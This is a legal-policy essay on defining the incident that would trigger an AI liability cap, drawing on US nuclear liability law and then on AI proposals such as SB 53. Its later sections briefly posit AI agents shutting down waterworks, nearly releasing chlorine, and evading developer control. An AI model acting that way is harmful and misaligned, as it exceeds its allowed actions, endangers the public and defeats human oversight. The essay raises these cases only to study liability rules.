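# Defining the incident that would trigger a cap on AI liability

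## What the trigger does in a capped liability regime

A liability cap is a legal limit on the total a company must pay for one accident. The United States has capped the liability of nuclear power plant owners since 1957, and many other countries do too. Some writers on AI policy now want a similar cap for companies that train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems.

A cap on nuclear liability applies per incident, so the law has to define an incident. That definition, the trigger, determines when the cap applies, which victims' claims fall under it and how much each victim can recover. A trigger for AI would be hard to draft because the harm may fall on many people in small amounts, appear years later, result from a criminal's use of AI or be difficult to trace to one model.

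### How ordinary tort law pays for harm

Tort law allows a person who suffers an injury or loss to sue whoever caused it and recover money. In negligence, the most common kind of claim, the victim must show that the defendant owed a duty to take care, breached it, and so caused the loss. Following an industry's usual practice does not prove that a defendant took enough care. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs had no receiver, but the court still found a breach of duty because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost without one.

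Without a cap, a victim who wins is entitled to recover the whole loss, but Trout (2024) points out in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that the defendant's wealth limits what can be collected. If a firm worth $5 billion does $50 billion of harm, most of the damages go unpaid. This limit applies without any definition of an incident. Each victim proves a separate claim, and the court generally doesn't need to ask whether two victims were harmed by the same event.

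### What a capped regime changes

According to a 2021 report by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the agency that licenses reactors, Congress passed the American nuclear liability law, the Price-Anderson Act, to make sure that money would be available to the public after an accident and to remove a barrier to private investment. The Act changes ordinary tort law on fault, insurance, who pays and how much, and what happens once the money runs out.

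Nuclear law usually imposes strict liability, so the victim doesn't have to prove that the defendant was careless. The Price-Anderson Act does this only in part. The Department of Energy's *Price-Anderson Act* (2023), a report to Congress, explains that the Act builds on the tort law of the state where the incident happens. Defendants lose certain defenses, which in effect makes them strictly liable, only after the authorities declare a severe event an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". After a lesser incident the cap still applies, but the victim may have to prove fault.

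Several companies may share the blame for a reactor accident, including the operator, the builder, a parts supplier and a shipper. Channeling directs all the liability, or its cost, to one party, usually the operator. The international nuclear treaties make the operator alone legally liable. Congress instead left the other companies open to suit and extended the operator's financial protection to anyone who turns out to be liable. The Department of Energy cites an example from the Senate's 1957 deliberations, in which a badly maintained engine brings an aircraft down on a reactor. The aircraft company may owe the neighbors damages, which the nuclear scheme covers.

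Each nuclear plant site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If the damage exceeds that sum, the owners of all the large reactors in the country must pay the excess in equal shares, up to about $158 million per reactor. These payments are called "retrospective premiums" because they fall due only after an accident. The owners may then owe a surcharge of up to 5 percent.

| Layer | Who pays | Most it can yield for one incident |
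|---|---|---|
| Primary insurance | Insurers of the site where the incident happened | $500 million |
| Retrospective premiums | Owners of every covered reactor | $14.9 to $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge of 5 percent | The same owners | $743 to $751 million |
| Total, which is also the cap | | $16.1 to $16.3 billion |
| Above the cap | Whoever Congress decides should pay | No fixed sum |

The ranges in the table come from a difference of one reactor. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) multiplies the amount per reactor by 95, for a total of about $16.3 billion. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Operators' Third Party Liability Amounts and Financial Security Limits* (2026) multiplies by 94, for about $16.1 billion. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* explains the difference: 94 reactors operate, and a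 unit at San Onofre in California no longer operates but still takes part in the pool. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026), updated in August, still counts 94 licensed reactors. The amounts per reactor date from a 2023 inflation adjustment, which the law requires every five years.

A full assessment would take over six years to collect because no owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year. The NRC can ask Congress to advance funds in the meantime.

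The cap equals the sum of these layers. The U.S. Code limits total liability "for a single nuclear incident" to the financial protection the law requires plus the surcharge. A regime can have the other features without a cap. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency lists Germany, Japan and Switzerland as countries where the operator's liability for a power reactor is unlimited, though each requires insurance or other security up to a fixed amount. In those countries, the definition of an incident still matters for the insurance, but it does not limit the total that victims can claim from the operator.

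American victims of a nuclear accident depend on Congress for compensation above the cap. After a court finds that claims may exceed the limit, the President has 90 days to send Congress a compensation plan. The Price-Anderson Act commits Congress to take whatever action it finds necessary for full and prompt compensation, but this does not give victims a right to payment. The Act names no source for the money, though Congress may levy it from the nuclear industry.

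### Four things that depend on the definition

The trigger brings a capped liability regime into effect and determines which claims move into it, how many caps are available, and who shares each cap.

Until an event meets the definition, reactor owners pay only their annual insurance premiums, which averaged about $1.1 million in 2025 for a site with one reactor. Once an event qualifies and the damage exceeds the site's own coverage, companies that had nothing to do with the accident also owe money for it. An owner in Arizona can owe $158 million per reactor for a meltdown in Pennsylvania, so everyone in the pool has a stake in how broad the definition is. Victims do too, because the regime can pay them quickly. During the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes, and later reimbursed more than 600 individuals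 and families for lost wages.

Once the regime applies, any suit over liability "arising out of or resulting from a nuclear incident or precautionary evacuation" becomes a "public liability action", which a federal district court can hear. The Act limits punitive damages, the extra sums that courts award to punish a defendant. It also gives victims three years from discovery of the harm to sue, replacing state deadlines that may already have passed. It excludes workers' compensation claims, acts of war, and damage to property on the site that was in use for the activity, but it covers sabotage and terrorism.

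In some parts of the United States, classifying a claim as nuclear can decide whether a victim wins at all, even when damages are far below the cap. In *Mazzocchio v. Cotter Corp.*, two sisters sued over exposure to radioactive material that the defendants had stored at a site in Missouri. The defendants argued that the complaint did not properly allege a breach of federal limits on radiation doses. The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, allowed the sisters to rely on the ordinary standards of care in state law. Appeals courts in other regions have held that only the federal standards count. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Leaves Door Open to State-Law-Based Tort Liability for Nuclear Licensees* (2026) puts the number of those courts at three, and Mondaq's *Supreme Court Leaves Price-Anderson Act Split In Place* puts it at five. The Supreme Court declined in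 May 2026 to settle the matter.

The scope of the trigger also affects ordinary insurance. Property and liability policies in the United States exclude nuclear accidents on the assumption that the Price-Anderson Act covers them. If an AI law led insurers to add a similar exclusion that was broader than the trigger, some victims would have neither access to the special fund nor an insured defendant to sue.

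The number of incidents determines how many caps apply. At Fukushima in Japan in 2011, three reactors at one plant released radioactivity at the same time, and the Congressional Research Service cites media reports of more than $90 billion in damage to the public. It calculates that a similar American disaster would have a limit of $47.8 billion, made up of one $500 million policy for the site and three times the retrospective layer of $15.8 billion. The statute sets its limit per incident, so that figure holds only if the three releases count as three incidents. If they count as one, the limit is about $16.3 billion, or $31.5 billion less for the same harm. A legislature can specify in the cap how to treat repeated incidents. Mexico's cap is 100 million pesos for each nuclear incident and 195 million for successive incidents at the same installation within twelve months.

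The cap then has to stretch over everyone whose claim belongs to that incident. The simplest method is pro rata reduction, which cuts all claims by the same proportion. When valid claims exceed the cap, each victim receives:

payment = loss × (cap ÷ total valid claims)

Suppose that the cap is $10 million and one incident produces $40 million of valid claims. The fund covers a quarter, so a woman with $200,000 of hospital bills receives $50,000. Now leave her injury as it is and change only the legal definition:

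- If the incident also takes in $10 million of lost business income, total claims rise to $50 million and she receives $40,000.
- If the law counts the same harm as two incidents with $20 million of claims each, there are two caps and she receives $100,000.
- If the definition leaves her out, she keeps an ordinary claim for the full $200,000, but she must prove it under ordinary tort law and hope that the defendant can pay.

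A broad trigger thus helps a victim who could not otherwise win or collect, and it hurts one who could.

Real schemes need not cut every claim equally. The original Act, *Pub. Law 85-256* (1957), let a court halt payments and apportion the money among claimants once a single incident appeared likely to exceed the limit. Today a federal court must approve a plan for prioritizing claims before payouts pass 15 percent of the funds. Some legal costs also come out of the capped sum. These rules have not been seriously tested, because no American nuclear incident has exhausted the primary layer of insurance. The Three Mile Island accident cost the insurers about $71 million in claims and litigation.

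### Why the question arises for AI

As of October 2026, no AI liability cap appears to be in force in any jurisdiction, though a law for one sector, such as automated vehicles, could contain one that has drawn little notice. The closest American texts take a different approach. Illinois bill *SB3444* would create a liability shield, which removes liability altogether if the developer meets certain conditions. The bill was still in committee in spring 2026, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. Because a shield is in effect a cap of zero, the number of caps that apply makes no difference, and there is no money to divide among claimants. The trigger for a shield therefore only has to determine when the rule applies and which claims it covers.

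Illinois has also enacted a separate law on frontier AI. *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, gives the law's maximum civil penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Those figures limit what a company pays the state for breaking the rules, but not the damages a victim could win in tort.

A trigger is also needed when the aim is to widen liability. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted a model state bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. According to its one-page summary, the bill would exempt deployers (the companies that put a model to use), end users and several other groups, and would leave negligence law in place. Someone would still have to decide which harms are catastrophic enough for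 strict liability to apply.

Proposals for a cap come from scholars. Trout would make frontier developers strictly and exclusively liable, up to a limit, for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that caused or easily could have caused catastrophic losses, and would require them to carry insurance. His main reason for the limit is that the risks are so large and uncertain that premiums would otherwise be prohibitive. This argument depends on how the trigger defines an incident, because an insurer that promises $10 billion per incident has limited its total exposure only if the number of incidents is also limited. If a single faulty model could produce one incident or five hundred, depending on how a court counts, a cap on each would do little to limit that exposure.

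Kierans and colleagues also use the Price-Anderson Act as a model, and suggest that a cap could encourage AI companies to adopt rigorous safety standards under federal certification. They grant a critic's point that nuclear weapons involve central control, physical constraints and discrete catastrophic events, and that none of these carries over to AI. They reply that their comparison is with civilian power stations. This reply does not fully address the problem of discrete events. A meltdown happens at a known site with a licensed operator, but even there, if three reactors fail together, people can dispute how many incidents occurred. An AI model may run in thousands of places at once, under the control of people its developer has never met.

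## How nuclear law defines its incident

The two triggers in American nuclear law have very different thresholds. The liability cap applies to any "nuclear incident", which can be as small as a leak that makes one neighbor ill. Defendants lose their defenses, which makes victims' claims easier to prove, only after a very bad accident has been officially declared an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence" (ENO).

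### The incident that brings in the cap

Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, a nuclear incident is "any occurrence" in the United States that causes injury, illness, death, damage to property or loss of its use through the "radioactive, toxic, explosive, or other hazardous properties" of nuclear material. The material must belong to one of three classes. Source material is uranium, thorium or their ores. Special nuclear material is plutonium or enriched uranium. Byproduct material includes anything a reactor has made radioactive and the tailings left from processing ore.

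The definition sets no minimum harm and no limit on how long the occurrence may last. It requires neither fault nor a declaration that an incident has happened. A fire that spreads uranium dust and poisons one neighbor counts as a nuclear incident even if the radiation is harmless, because uranium is also a toxic metal. A truck hitting a visitor in a reactor's parking lot does not count, because the injury has nothing to do with nuclear material. The list of materials is the main limit on the definition's scope, and a laboratory can usually establish whether one of them was present.

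The harm may occur abroad. For Department of Energy contractors, the occurrence may also be abroad, and in 2024 Congress dropped the requirement that the United States own the material involved.

### The occurrence that makes claims easier

To qualify as an extraordinary nuclear occurrence (ENO), an event must have released substantial amounts of nuclear material or radiation offsite, and it must have caused, or be likely to cause, substantial damage to people or property there. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or the Secretary of Energy, depending on the facility, must make both findings. The decision is final, and the U.S. Code bars courts from reviewing it.

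The NRC's *Determination* (1980), its ruling on the Three Mile Island accident, describes what a victim gains from a finding that an accident was an extraordinary nuclear occurrence (ENO). The victim no longer has to prove negligence and has more time to sue, and the defendants cannot argue that the victim contributed to the injury. The victim must still prove that they were injured, that the accident caused the injury, and how much the injury cost. An ENO finding would therefore be little help to a cancer patient who cannot show that radiation from the plant caused the disease.

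Congress required written criteria for the two findings, and the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, published them in 1968. The current text is in *Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrences*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR). An event must meet both criteria, but it can meet each one by satisfying any of the tests listed under it. Radiation doses are in rems, a unit that reflects radiation's effect on the body.

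| Criterion | Test | What the NRC must find |
|---|---|---|
| I: substantial release | Dose | Someone offsite was, could have been or might be exposed to more than 20 rem to the whole body or bone marrow, 30 rem to the thyroid or another organ, or 60 rem to the skin |
| I: substantial release | Contamination | At least 100 square meters of offsite property exceed set radiation levels; after a transport accident, any area is enough |
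| II: substantial damage | Physical injury | Five or more people offsite died or went to the hospital within 30 days, with objective clinical evidence of injury |
| II: substantial damage | Large losses | One person lost $2.5 million or more, or everyone together lost $5 million or more |
| II: substantial damage | Widespread losses | At least 50 people each lost $5,000 or more, and total losses reached $1 million |

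The damage findings can be based on probable losses, but deaths and hospitalizations must have actually happened. Financial losses include the cost of cleaning up property, the loss of its use, and money that people lose by taking appropriate measures to avoid exposure. Unlike the premiums that reactor owners owe after an accident, the dollar thresholds for these losses have not changed since 1968, so inflation has made them easier to meet each year.

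The contamination threshold depends on the type of radiation and on who owns the land. For plutonium and similar elements, it is 0.35 microcuries per square meter, but ten times higher on land that the plant's owner holds or leases next to the site.

Criterion I also allows the release to come from "an event comprised of one or more related happenings", so a series of linked leaks can count together. The regulation does not specify how closely the happenings must be related.

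The Atomic Energy Commission intended the first criterion to establish that something exceptional had happened and the second to establish that it had done serious harm. It warned that the release levels were administrative thresholds, not the doses at which radiation starts to injure people. It set these levels so low that it thought an event was extremely unlikely to meet the damage criterion without exceeding them, but Three Mile Island put that assumption in doubt.

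The NRC can start the procedure itself, or an affected person, a plant owner or an insurer can petition for it. If the agency does not expect to have enough information within seven days of learning about the event, it must publish a notice asking for evidence. If it has not found the event extraordinary within 90 days of the notice, the event legally counts as not extraordinary, unless the agency publishes an extension. Delay therefore works against victims, who cannot challenge the result in court.

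### Three Mile Island fails the test

The accident began on March 28, 1979, at the second reactor of the Three Mile Island plant. It badly damaged the reactor, and the governor of Pennsylvania advised some people within five miles to leave. The NRC published its notice on July 23, almost four months later. A staff panel then reviewed the evidence, held a hearing in Harrisburg at which seven people spoke, and reported at the end of the year. On April 16, 1980, the NRC ruled that the accident was not an ENO. According to the NRC, objective tests were meant to be ones officials could apply soon after an accident, to speed up payments, but this decision took more than a year.

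The panel had to decide when the accident ended before anyone could compare doses with the thresholds. It chose May 9, when all discharges from the reactor had fallen back to the levels that regulations allow in normal operation, so the accident lasted 43 days. The panel acknowledged that the damaged reactor might release more radiation later, but concluded that any later release above the normal limits would be a separate nuclear incident.

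Lawyers for residents who had filed class actions objected that a negative decision was premature while further releases were possible. Cleaning up the reactor might take several more years. The NRC replied that Congress wanted a quick decision and that the federal court in Harrisburg needed to know which rules to apply. It agreed with its staff that a later release would be a new incident.

Dividing events this way could hurt or help the same victims. Radiation from a later leak would not count toward the ENO thresholds for the first accident, which makes an ENO finding less likely. But if the later leak is a separate incident, it also has its own liability cap. The NRC was deciding only whether the defendants should lose their defenses, and its choice of dates would not necessarily bind a court deciding how many caps applied.

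The panel also had to decide what "could have been" exposed means. It calculated doses for several imaginary people. One stood where instruments had recorded the highest doses, although nobody is known to have been there. Another stayed outdoors at the most exposed spots just beyond the site boundary for as long as the releases lasted. A third could sense where the radiation was strongest and kept moving there throughout the accident.

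Even these extreme estimates were 4 to 25 times lower than the dose thresholds. The best estimate for a realistic case was at least ten times lower still. The highest dose anyone actually received was probably about 0.075 rem, compared with a whole-body threshold of 20 rem. Ground contamination was also below the thresholds, by a factor of about six for beta radiation and several hundred for gamma radiation.

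The residents' lawyers argued that a child who remained downwind at the site boundary for all 43 days could receive a thyroid dose that reached the threshold. The NRC refused to consider this scenario, even though it had accepted the hypothetical adult who followed the radiation around. These positions are consistent because both scenarios overstate any real person's exposure, so they can show that everyone stayed below the threshold but not that anyone reached it. The NRC added that it treated the thresholds as a guide and would find Criterion I met if reasonable calculations reached the general range of tens of rems.

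The NRC made no finding on Criterion II. By then insurers had paid most of the losses directly connected with the evacuation. Other residents were suing over mental suffering, lower property values and lost business, and the NRC thought only long litigation could establish what those losses were worth. It also doubted that Congress had meant to count losses not caused by a substantial release of radiation. Because the accident had not met the first criterion, no finding on the second could have changed the outcome.

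As a result, the Harrisburg court had to apply ordinary state tort law. The residents could claim against a pool that then totaled $560 million, but they might have to prove negligence to collect. The NRC conceded that the accident was "extraordinary" in the everyday sense and expressed reservations about both its own criteria and Congress's definition. Commissioner Victor Gilinsky thought the criteria reflected an outdated and overly relaxed view of acceptable doses.

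### Two decades of argument over the criteria

In July 1979, two advocacy groups, the Public Citizen Litigation Group and the Critical Mass Energy Project, had petitioned the NRC on behalf of five people from Middletown, near the plant, to declare the accident an ENO and to change the criteria. The 1980 decision settled the first request. The NRC did not reject the second until October 2000, in *Criteria for an Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrence* (2000).

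In between, the agency came close to agreeing. William Travers, then the NRC's senior staff official, reviewed the history in a paper for the commissioners, *Withdrawal of Proposed Rule and Denial of Petition for Rulemaking* (2000). He explained that Congress had pictured a catastrophe that released large amounts of radiation quickly, not a long accident that frightened people and drove some of them from their homes without exposing them to much radiation.

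The NRC identified three weaknesses in 1985. Doctors had no conclusive test for radiation injury, partly because psychological stress can produce some of the same symptoms. Financial losses were hard to measure quickly. The dose thresholds also differed from the lower levels at which the Environmental Protection Agency advised officials to take protective action, such as evacuating people. The agency then proposed three alternatives:

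- Option 1 would have lowered the whole-body threshold from 20 rem to 5 rem. The injury test would have required five or more people to receive a dose high enough to cause radiation sickness, in place of clinical evidence.
- Option 2 used the same lower threshold but replaced the injury test with a collective dose of 100,000 person-rem within 50 miles. This is the sum of everyone's doses, so 100,000 people who each received one rem would meet it.
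- Option 3 would have merged the two criteria. A dose of more than 10 rads in the air over 24 hours, or contamination that made property unfit for normal use, would have been enough without any estimate of damage. A rad measures the energy that radiation deposits.

Options 1 and 2 also replaced the estimates of property damage with figures that officials could collect soon after an accident, such as the number of people who had left their homes or lost their jobs. Option 2 relied least on identifiable victims, since it would have let the NRC find substantial damage when a small dose reached a great many people, even if nobody could say which of them would become ill.

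Ten of the 27 letters the NRC received took a position on changing the criteria. Eight, representing about 21 organizations, many of them electric utilities, opposed a change. The other two, from state agencies in Illinois and Mississippi, supported a change. A utility official had warned in an earlier comment that a lower threshold would raise insurance premiums and might eventually make coverage hard to obtain.

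The NRC sided with the opponents. A dose of 5 rem does not normally produce symptoms, so Options 1 and 2 could have led the agency to declare an ENO without any detectable radiation injury. Option 3 conflicted with the statute, which requires separate findings on release and damage. The agency also decided that its earlier worries about measurement were exaggerated, because economists had developed methods for estimating the losses from an accident.

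It cited Three Mile Island in support. By 2000, payments for that accident had passed $70 million, mostly for evacuation costs, but nobody had reported a death or injury due to it. The financial threshold of $5 million would therefore probably be met well before the injury threshold.

The same figures also support the petitioners. If evacuation costs count, as the regulation's list of losses suggests, the accident did at least 14 times the damage that Criterion II requires and failed to qualify only because too little radiation escaped. The NRC's staff recognized in 1979 that an even worse accident could force the evacuation of a whole region while releasing very little radiation. Better estimates of damage would not help the victims of such an accident, because the statute itself requires a substantial release and only Congress could change that requirement.

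### Evacuation without a release

Congress addressed part of this problem in 1988, when it amended the Price-Anderson Act to cover liability for a "precautionary evacuation." The National Law Review traces those amendments to the accident at Three Mile Island.

The definition covers an evacuation under two conditions. First, an event that is not itself a nuclear incident must create an imminent danger of injury or property damage from radiation and cause the evacuation. Second, a state or local official with legal authority must have started the evacuation after reasonably deciding that public safety required it. Families can then claim for their losses even if no radiation leaves the plant, and the state can claim its reasonable additional costs. As worded, the definition does not cover people who leave on their own judgment before any official acts.

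After the amendment, the ENO test still requires a release. People who leave their homes as a precaution can use the nuclear scheme, but they may have to prove negligence.

It also created an oddity in the cap, which limits liability "for a single nuclear incident", while the U.S. Code defines a precautionary evacuation as the result of an event "not classified as a nuclear incident". Read literally, the cap does not mention the cost of an evacuation that ends without a release. No one has litigated the point because the sums have never been large enough. A legislature that adds near misses to a capped scheme should state whether the cap covers them.

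### Leaks that last for decades

A nuclear incident, as the law defines it, need not be a discrete event. One objection to using nuclear law as a model for AI is that nuclear accidents are discrete events and harm from AI may not be, but that contrast holds only for the extraordinary nuclear occurrence (ENO), which Congress designed with a sudden disaster in mind.

*Matthews v. Centrus Energy*, which the Sixth Circuit decided in October 2021, concerned the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant in Ohio. The plant enriched uranium for weapons and later for power stations. Three neighbors and the estate of a fourth person sued in state court, claiming that radioactive material from the plant had injured them and damaged their property. They expressly declined to rely on the Price-Anderson Act. According to the law firm Pillsbury, they argued that the plant had been leaking for decades and that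 such "ongoing releases" were not nuclear incidents.

The court found no basis for excluding slow leaks. It held that the claims, however the complaint labeled them, were about harm from radioactive material and therefore fell under the Act. This ended the case because the Act displaced the claims under Ohio law and the plaintiffs had made no claim under the Act itself (Justia, *Matthews v. Centrus Energy Corp.*, 2021).

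Injured people may fight to stay out of a compensation scheme because of the burden of proof that comes with it in much of the country. In *McGlone v. Centrus Energy*, another suit against the same company, as reported on vLex, the court required the plaintiffs to show that the defendants had released radiation above federal limits, that they had been exposed to it, and that it had caused their injuries. Under that test, a plant could leak for forty years and owe its neighbors nothing if it stayed within the limits.

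In January 2022 the Eighth Circuit read the definition just as broadly in *Banks v. Cotter Corp.* Landowners near St. Louis claimed that radioactive waste had polluted Coldwater Creek and its floodplain. The trial judge had held that the Act covers only defendants with an indemnity agreement, a contract in which the government promises to pay their liabilities. According to the Federalist Society, the judge relied on statutory language about a location specified in such an agreement. In the Code, that language defines "offsite" for an ENO and does not appear in the definition of a nuclear incident.

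The appeals court reversed the ruling. The Act does not define "occurrence", so the judges gave the word its ordinary meaning, "something that takes place". According to Justia's summary of the decision, *In Re* (2022), federal courts can hear claims over all nuclear incidents, even if the defendant has no indemnity agreement.

*Mazzocchio*, the case that the Supreme Court declined to hear in May 2026, involves the same creek. The history of the waste shows how much the word "occurrence" leaves undecided. The company Mallinckrodt processed uranium in downtown St. Louis and moved the waste to a site near the airport. Some of it then went to a second site about a mile down the creek, where Cotter took control of it. Cotter dried much of this waste and shipped it away by rail, and the rest went into soil that ended up in a landfill. The two sisters who sued suspect that exposure to the waste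 caused their cancers.

Judge Arnold (2024), in *Nikki Mazzocchio v. Cotter Corporation*, accepted that the definition of a nuclear incident is broad but did not think this deprived the sisters of state tort law. Under the Act, courts take their rules from the state where the incident happened, unless those rules conflict with the Act's liability provisions. He found nothing in those provisions about federal dose limits. He also relied on *Silkwood* (1984), in which the Supreme Court held that Congress had chosen to tolerate the tension between federal safety rules and state damages awards. The NRC had said in 1986 that compliance with its regulations did not protect a company from liability.

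The Eighth Circuit's ruling may not last. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter, the federal government told the Supreme Court that the ruling was wrong, but advised it to wait until it was clear whether the difference between state and federal standards would affect the result. *Supreme Court declines to hear case involving St. Louis contamination* (Nuclear News, 2026) reported that the justices refused the case without giving reasons.

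These decisions make it hard to argue that a nuclear incident must be short, sudden or even noticeable at the time, but they do not decide how many incidents a long leak contains. *Matthews* and *Banks* concerned which court should hear the case and which law should apply, and the number of occurrences did not affect either question. The judges could therefore read the definition broadly without multiplying anyone's liability cap.

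The number of incidents matters more when the government has to pay. In a separate dispute with Cotter, the United States objects in its *Reply Brief for the Petitioner* (2026) that an appeals court ruling could give private companies up to $16.6 billion of public money for every nuclear incident they cause. That figure is a maximum, and it comes from a party that wanted the ruling overturned. But because it applies per incident, the government's maximum exposure would triple if the airport site, the second site and the landfill each counted separately.

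### Claims that fall short of an incident

Every trigger has a minimum threshold, and the law needs a rule for people who fall just below it. The leading American case is *Cook v. Rockwell*, about the Rocky Flats nuclear weapons plant in Colorado. Justia's *Cook v. Rockwell International* (2015) describes how FBI agents raided the plant in 1989 and found that workers had mishandled radioactive waste for years. Some of the waste had reached nearby soil and groundwater.

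Property owners sued the plant's two operators, Dow and Rockwell, the following year. In 2006 a jury awarded them about $177 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. With interest, the judgment came to $926 million.

The Tenth Circuit overturned the award in 2010. *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (Van Wart, Weidenhammer and colleagues, 2015), the operators' later appeal to the Supreme Court, sets out the reasoning. A plaintiff who relies on the Price-Anderson Act must prove an injury that qualifies as a nuclear incident. The trial judge had let the jury find for the owners if even a single atom of plutonium contaminated their land and created a risk. The appeals court held that the presence of plutonium alone is not property damage, because Congress could have listed contamination as a type of harm and did not.

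The owners then conceded that no nuclear incident had occurred and asked instead for judgment under Colorado's law of nuisance, which protects people's use and enjoyment of their land. In 2015 the Tenth Circuit allowed them to pursue this claim. Judge Neil Gorsuch, now a Supreme Court justice, wrote that the concession did not mean "the defendants are insulated from any liability", as Courthouse News reported.

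The decision rests on two separate grounds. Morgan Lewis' *Tenth Circuit Finds Price-Anderson Act Does Not Preempt Nuisance Claims* explains that the court found that Dow and Rockwell had given up the argument that the Act barred the nuisance claims, and that the argument would have failed anyway. Another court could treat the operators' litigation mistake as the basis for the decision and give less weight to the second ground.

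Van Wart and colleagues argued that plaintiffs must recover under the Act or not at all, and that the ruling exposed the industry and the government to "potentially boundless liability". Although they were writing for the defendants, they identified a real problem. A landowner who proves something less than a nuclear incident may escape the cap and the limits on punitive damages that the Act applies to a landowner who proves one. But under the defendants' rule, people with a genuine loss of a kind that the Act does not recognize would have no remedy in any court.

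The State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2021) lists *Cook* among the cases that the Sixth Circuit distinguished in *Matthews*. As a result, courts can treat similar homeowners very differently. A Colorado homeowner who fails to prove a nuclear incident may fall back on state law, while an Ohio homeowner who sues over radiation and refuses to invoke the Act loses every claim. The drafter of a cap for large disasters needs to decide which result should follow when the harm turns out to be smaller.

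### The wording of the international conventions

Two treaties underlie most nuclear liability law outside the United States. The Paris Convention of 1960 covers mainly Western European countries, and the Vienna Convention of 1963 is open to countries worldwide. In their current versions, both define a nuclear incident as any occurrence "or series of occurrences having the same origin" that causes nuclear damage. The American definition does not include the phrase about a series. The closest American counterpart is the reference to "related happenings" in the ENO regulation.

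The treaty wording gives courts a basis for deciding how to treat an accident with several stages. At Three Mile Island, the NRC separated later releases from the original accident because radiation had returned to normal levels in between. A court applying the treaties would instead ask where the later releases came from. If workers cleaning up the wrecked reactor let more radiation escape, lawyers for the victims and the operator could argue over whether that release originated in the 1979 accident or in the workers' own mistake.

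The treaties also handle near misses differently. A 1997 amendment to the Vienna Convention extends the term "nuclear incident" to an occurrence that "creates a grave and imminent threat" of nuclear damage, but only for the cost of preventive measures. The Paris Convention leaves threats out of its definition of an incident but includes them in its definition of preventive measures, so reasonable steps taken after a threatening event can also qualify for compensation.

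Under the amended Vienna text, the threat itself counts as an incident and the operator's limit applies to it, which avoids the American difficulty over evacuations and the cap. The text also depends less on an official's order, because any person may take preventive measures and claim their reasonable cost, subject to any approval national law requires.

The treaties' phrase about common origin works less well for a plant like Portsmouth. Decades of leaks might come from one bad design, a lax maintenance policy or hundreds of unrelated faults in pipes and seals. The treaties do not specify how far back a court should trace the origin. A court that stopped at each faulty seal would count hundreds of incidents, while one that went back to the policy that left them all unrepaired might count only one.

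## What kind of event would count for AI

Nuclear law can identify an incident by the hazardous material involved, but harm from AI involves no such material. A model produces text, code and commands to other software, most of which a person could also have written. A trigger for AI therefore needs another way to distinguish a frontier AI disaster from a burglary or power cut that happened to involve a computer.

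Laws, bills and proposals offer five substitutes: a list of threats, a type of technical failure, conduct that would be a crime if a person did it, damage to critical infrastructure, and a class of model defined by the computing power used to train it.

### Trout's Critical AI Occurrence

Trout suggests four kinds of criteria that a law might use to identify Critical AI Occurrences (CAIOs), the events that would trigger his proposed cap:

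- monetary thresholds
- specific technical failures
- types of threat, such as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons
- the people or objects affected, such as critical infrastructure

He does not choose among the four criteria or say whether an event must meet one or all of them. Suppose an AI agent, a program that takes actions on its own, shuts down a small town's waterworks for a day. If any one criterion is enough, this is a CAIO because waterworks are critical infrastructure. If an event must meet all four, a terrorist attack that kills thousands might not qualify, because a model that helped the terrorist may have worked as designed.

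Once an event qualifies, the developer loses most defenses based on its own care or the victim's behavior. It could still argue that a claimant wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit their own losses. Victims cannot sue anyone else. Trout would set the cap well above what the developer could pay from its own resources. He doubts that a cap far above, say, $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects it would only make them do less.

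Trout's definition also covers near misses, events that "easily could have caused" catastrophic losses. Suppose an AI agent almost releases chlorine over a city and injures three workers before an operator stops it. The workers could claim compensation without proving fault, but they would lose the right to sue the chemical plant. The cap would hardly affect them because their losses are small. A court would also have to decide how close the city came to disaster. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could estimate the dose a hypothetical bystander would have received at Three Mile Island, but no one has a comparable method for AI.

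*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a separate government program for risks too large to insure. Officials would name particular disasters and ask experts how likely a model of a given size is to cause each one. They would use the answers to set the fees that developers pay in advance, not to decide which victims can claim after an event.

### California's list of events

California has gone further than Trout in naming events, though for a different purpose. Its law SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety plans and all frontier developers to report dangerous incidents. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the text. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to mass casualties or very large property losses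 in a single incident. The model must do one of three things:

- provide expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available in similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. If a capped regime kept the government exclusion, the victims of a lawful military operation that used a frontier model would have no claim on the fund.

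### A list of threats

A CBRN attack is the easiest event to recognize. Investigators can identify a nerve agent or an engineered virus in a laboratory, much as they can identify uranium, but the sample will not show whether a model helped to make it. They need the attacker's conversations with the model to establish that. Those may be on the developer's servers or, if the attacker ran a downloaded copy, on a laptop that investigators may never find.

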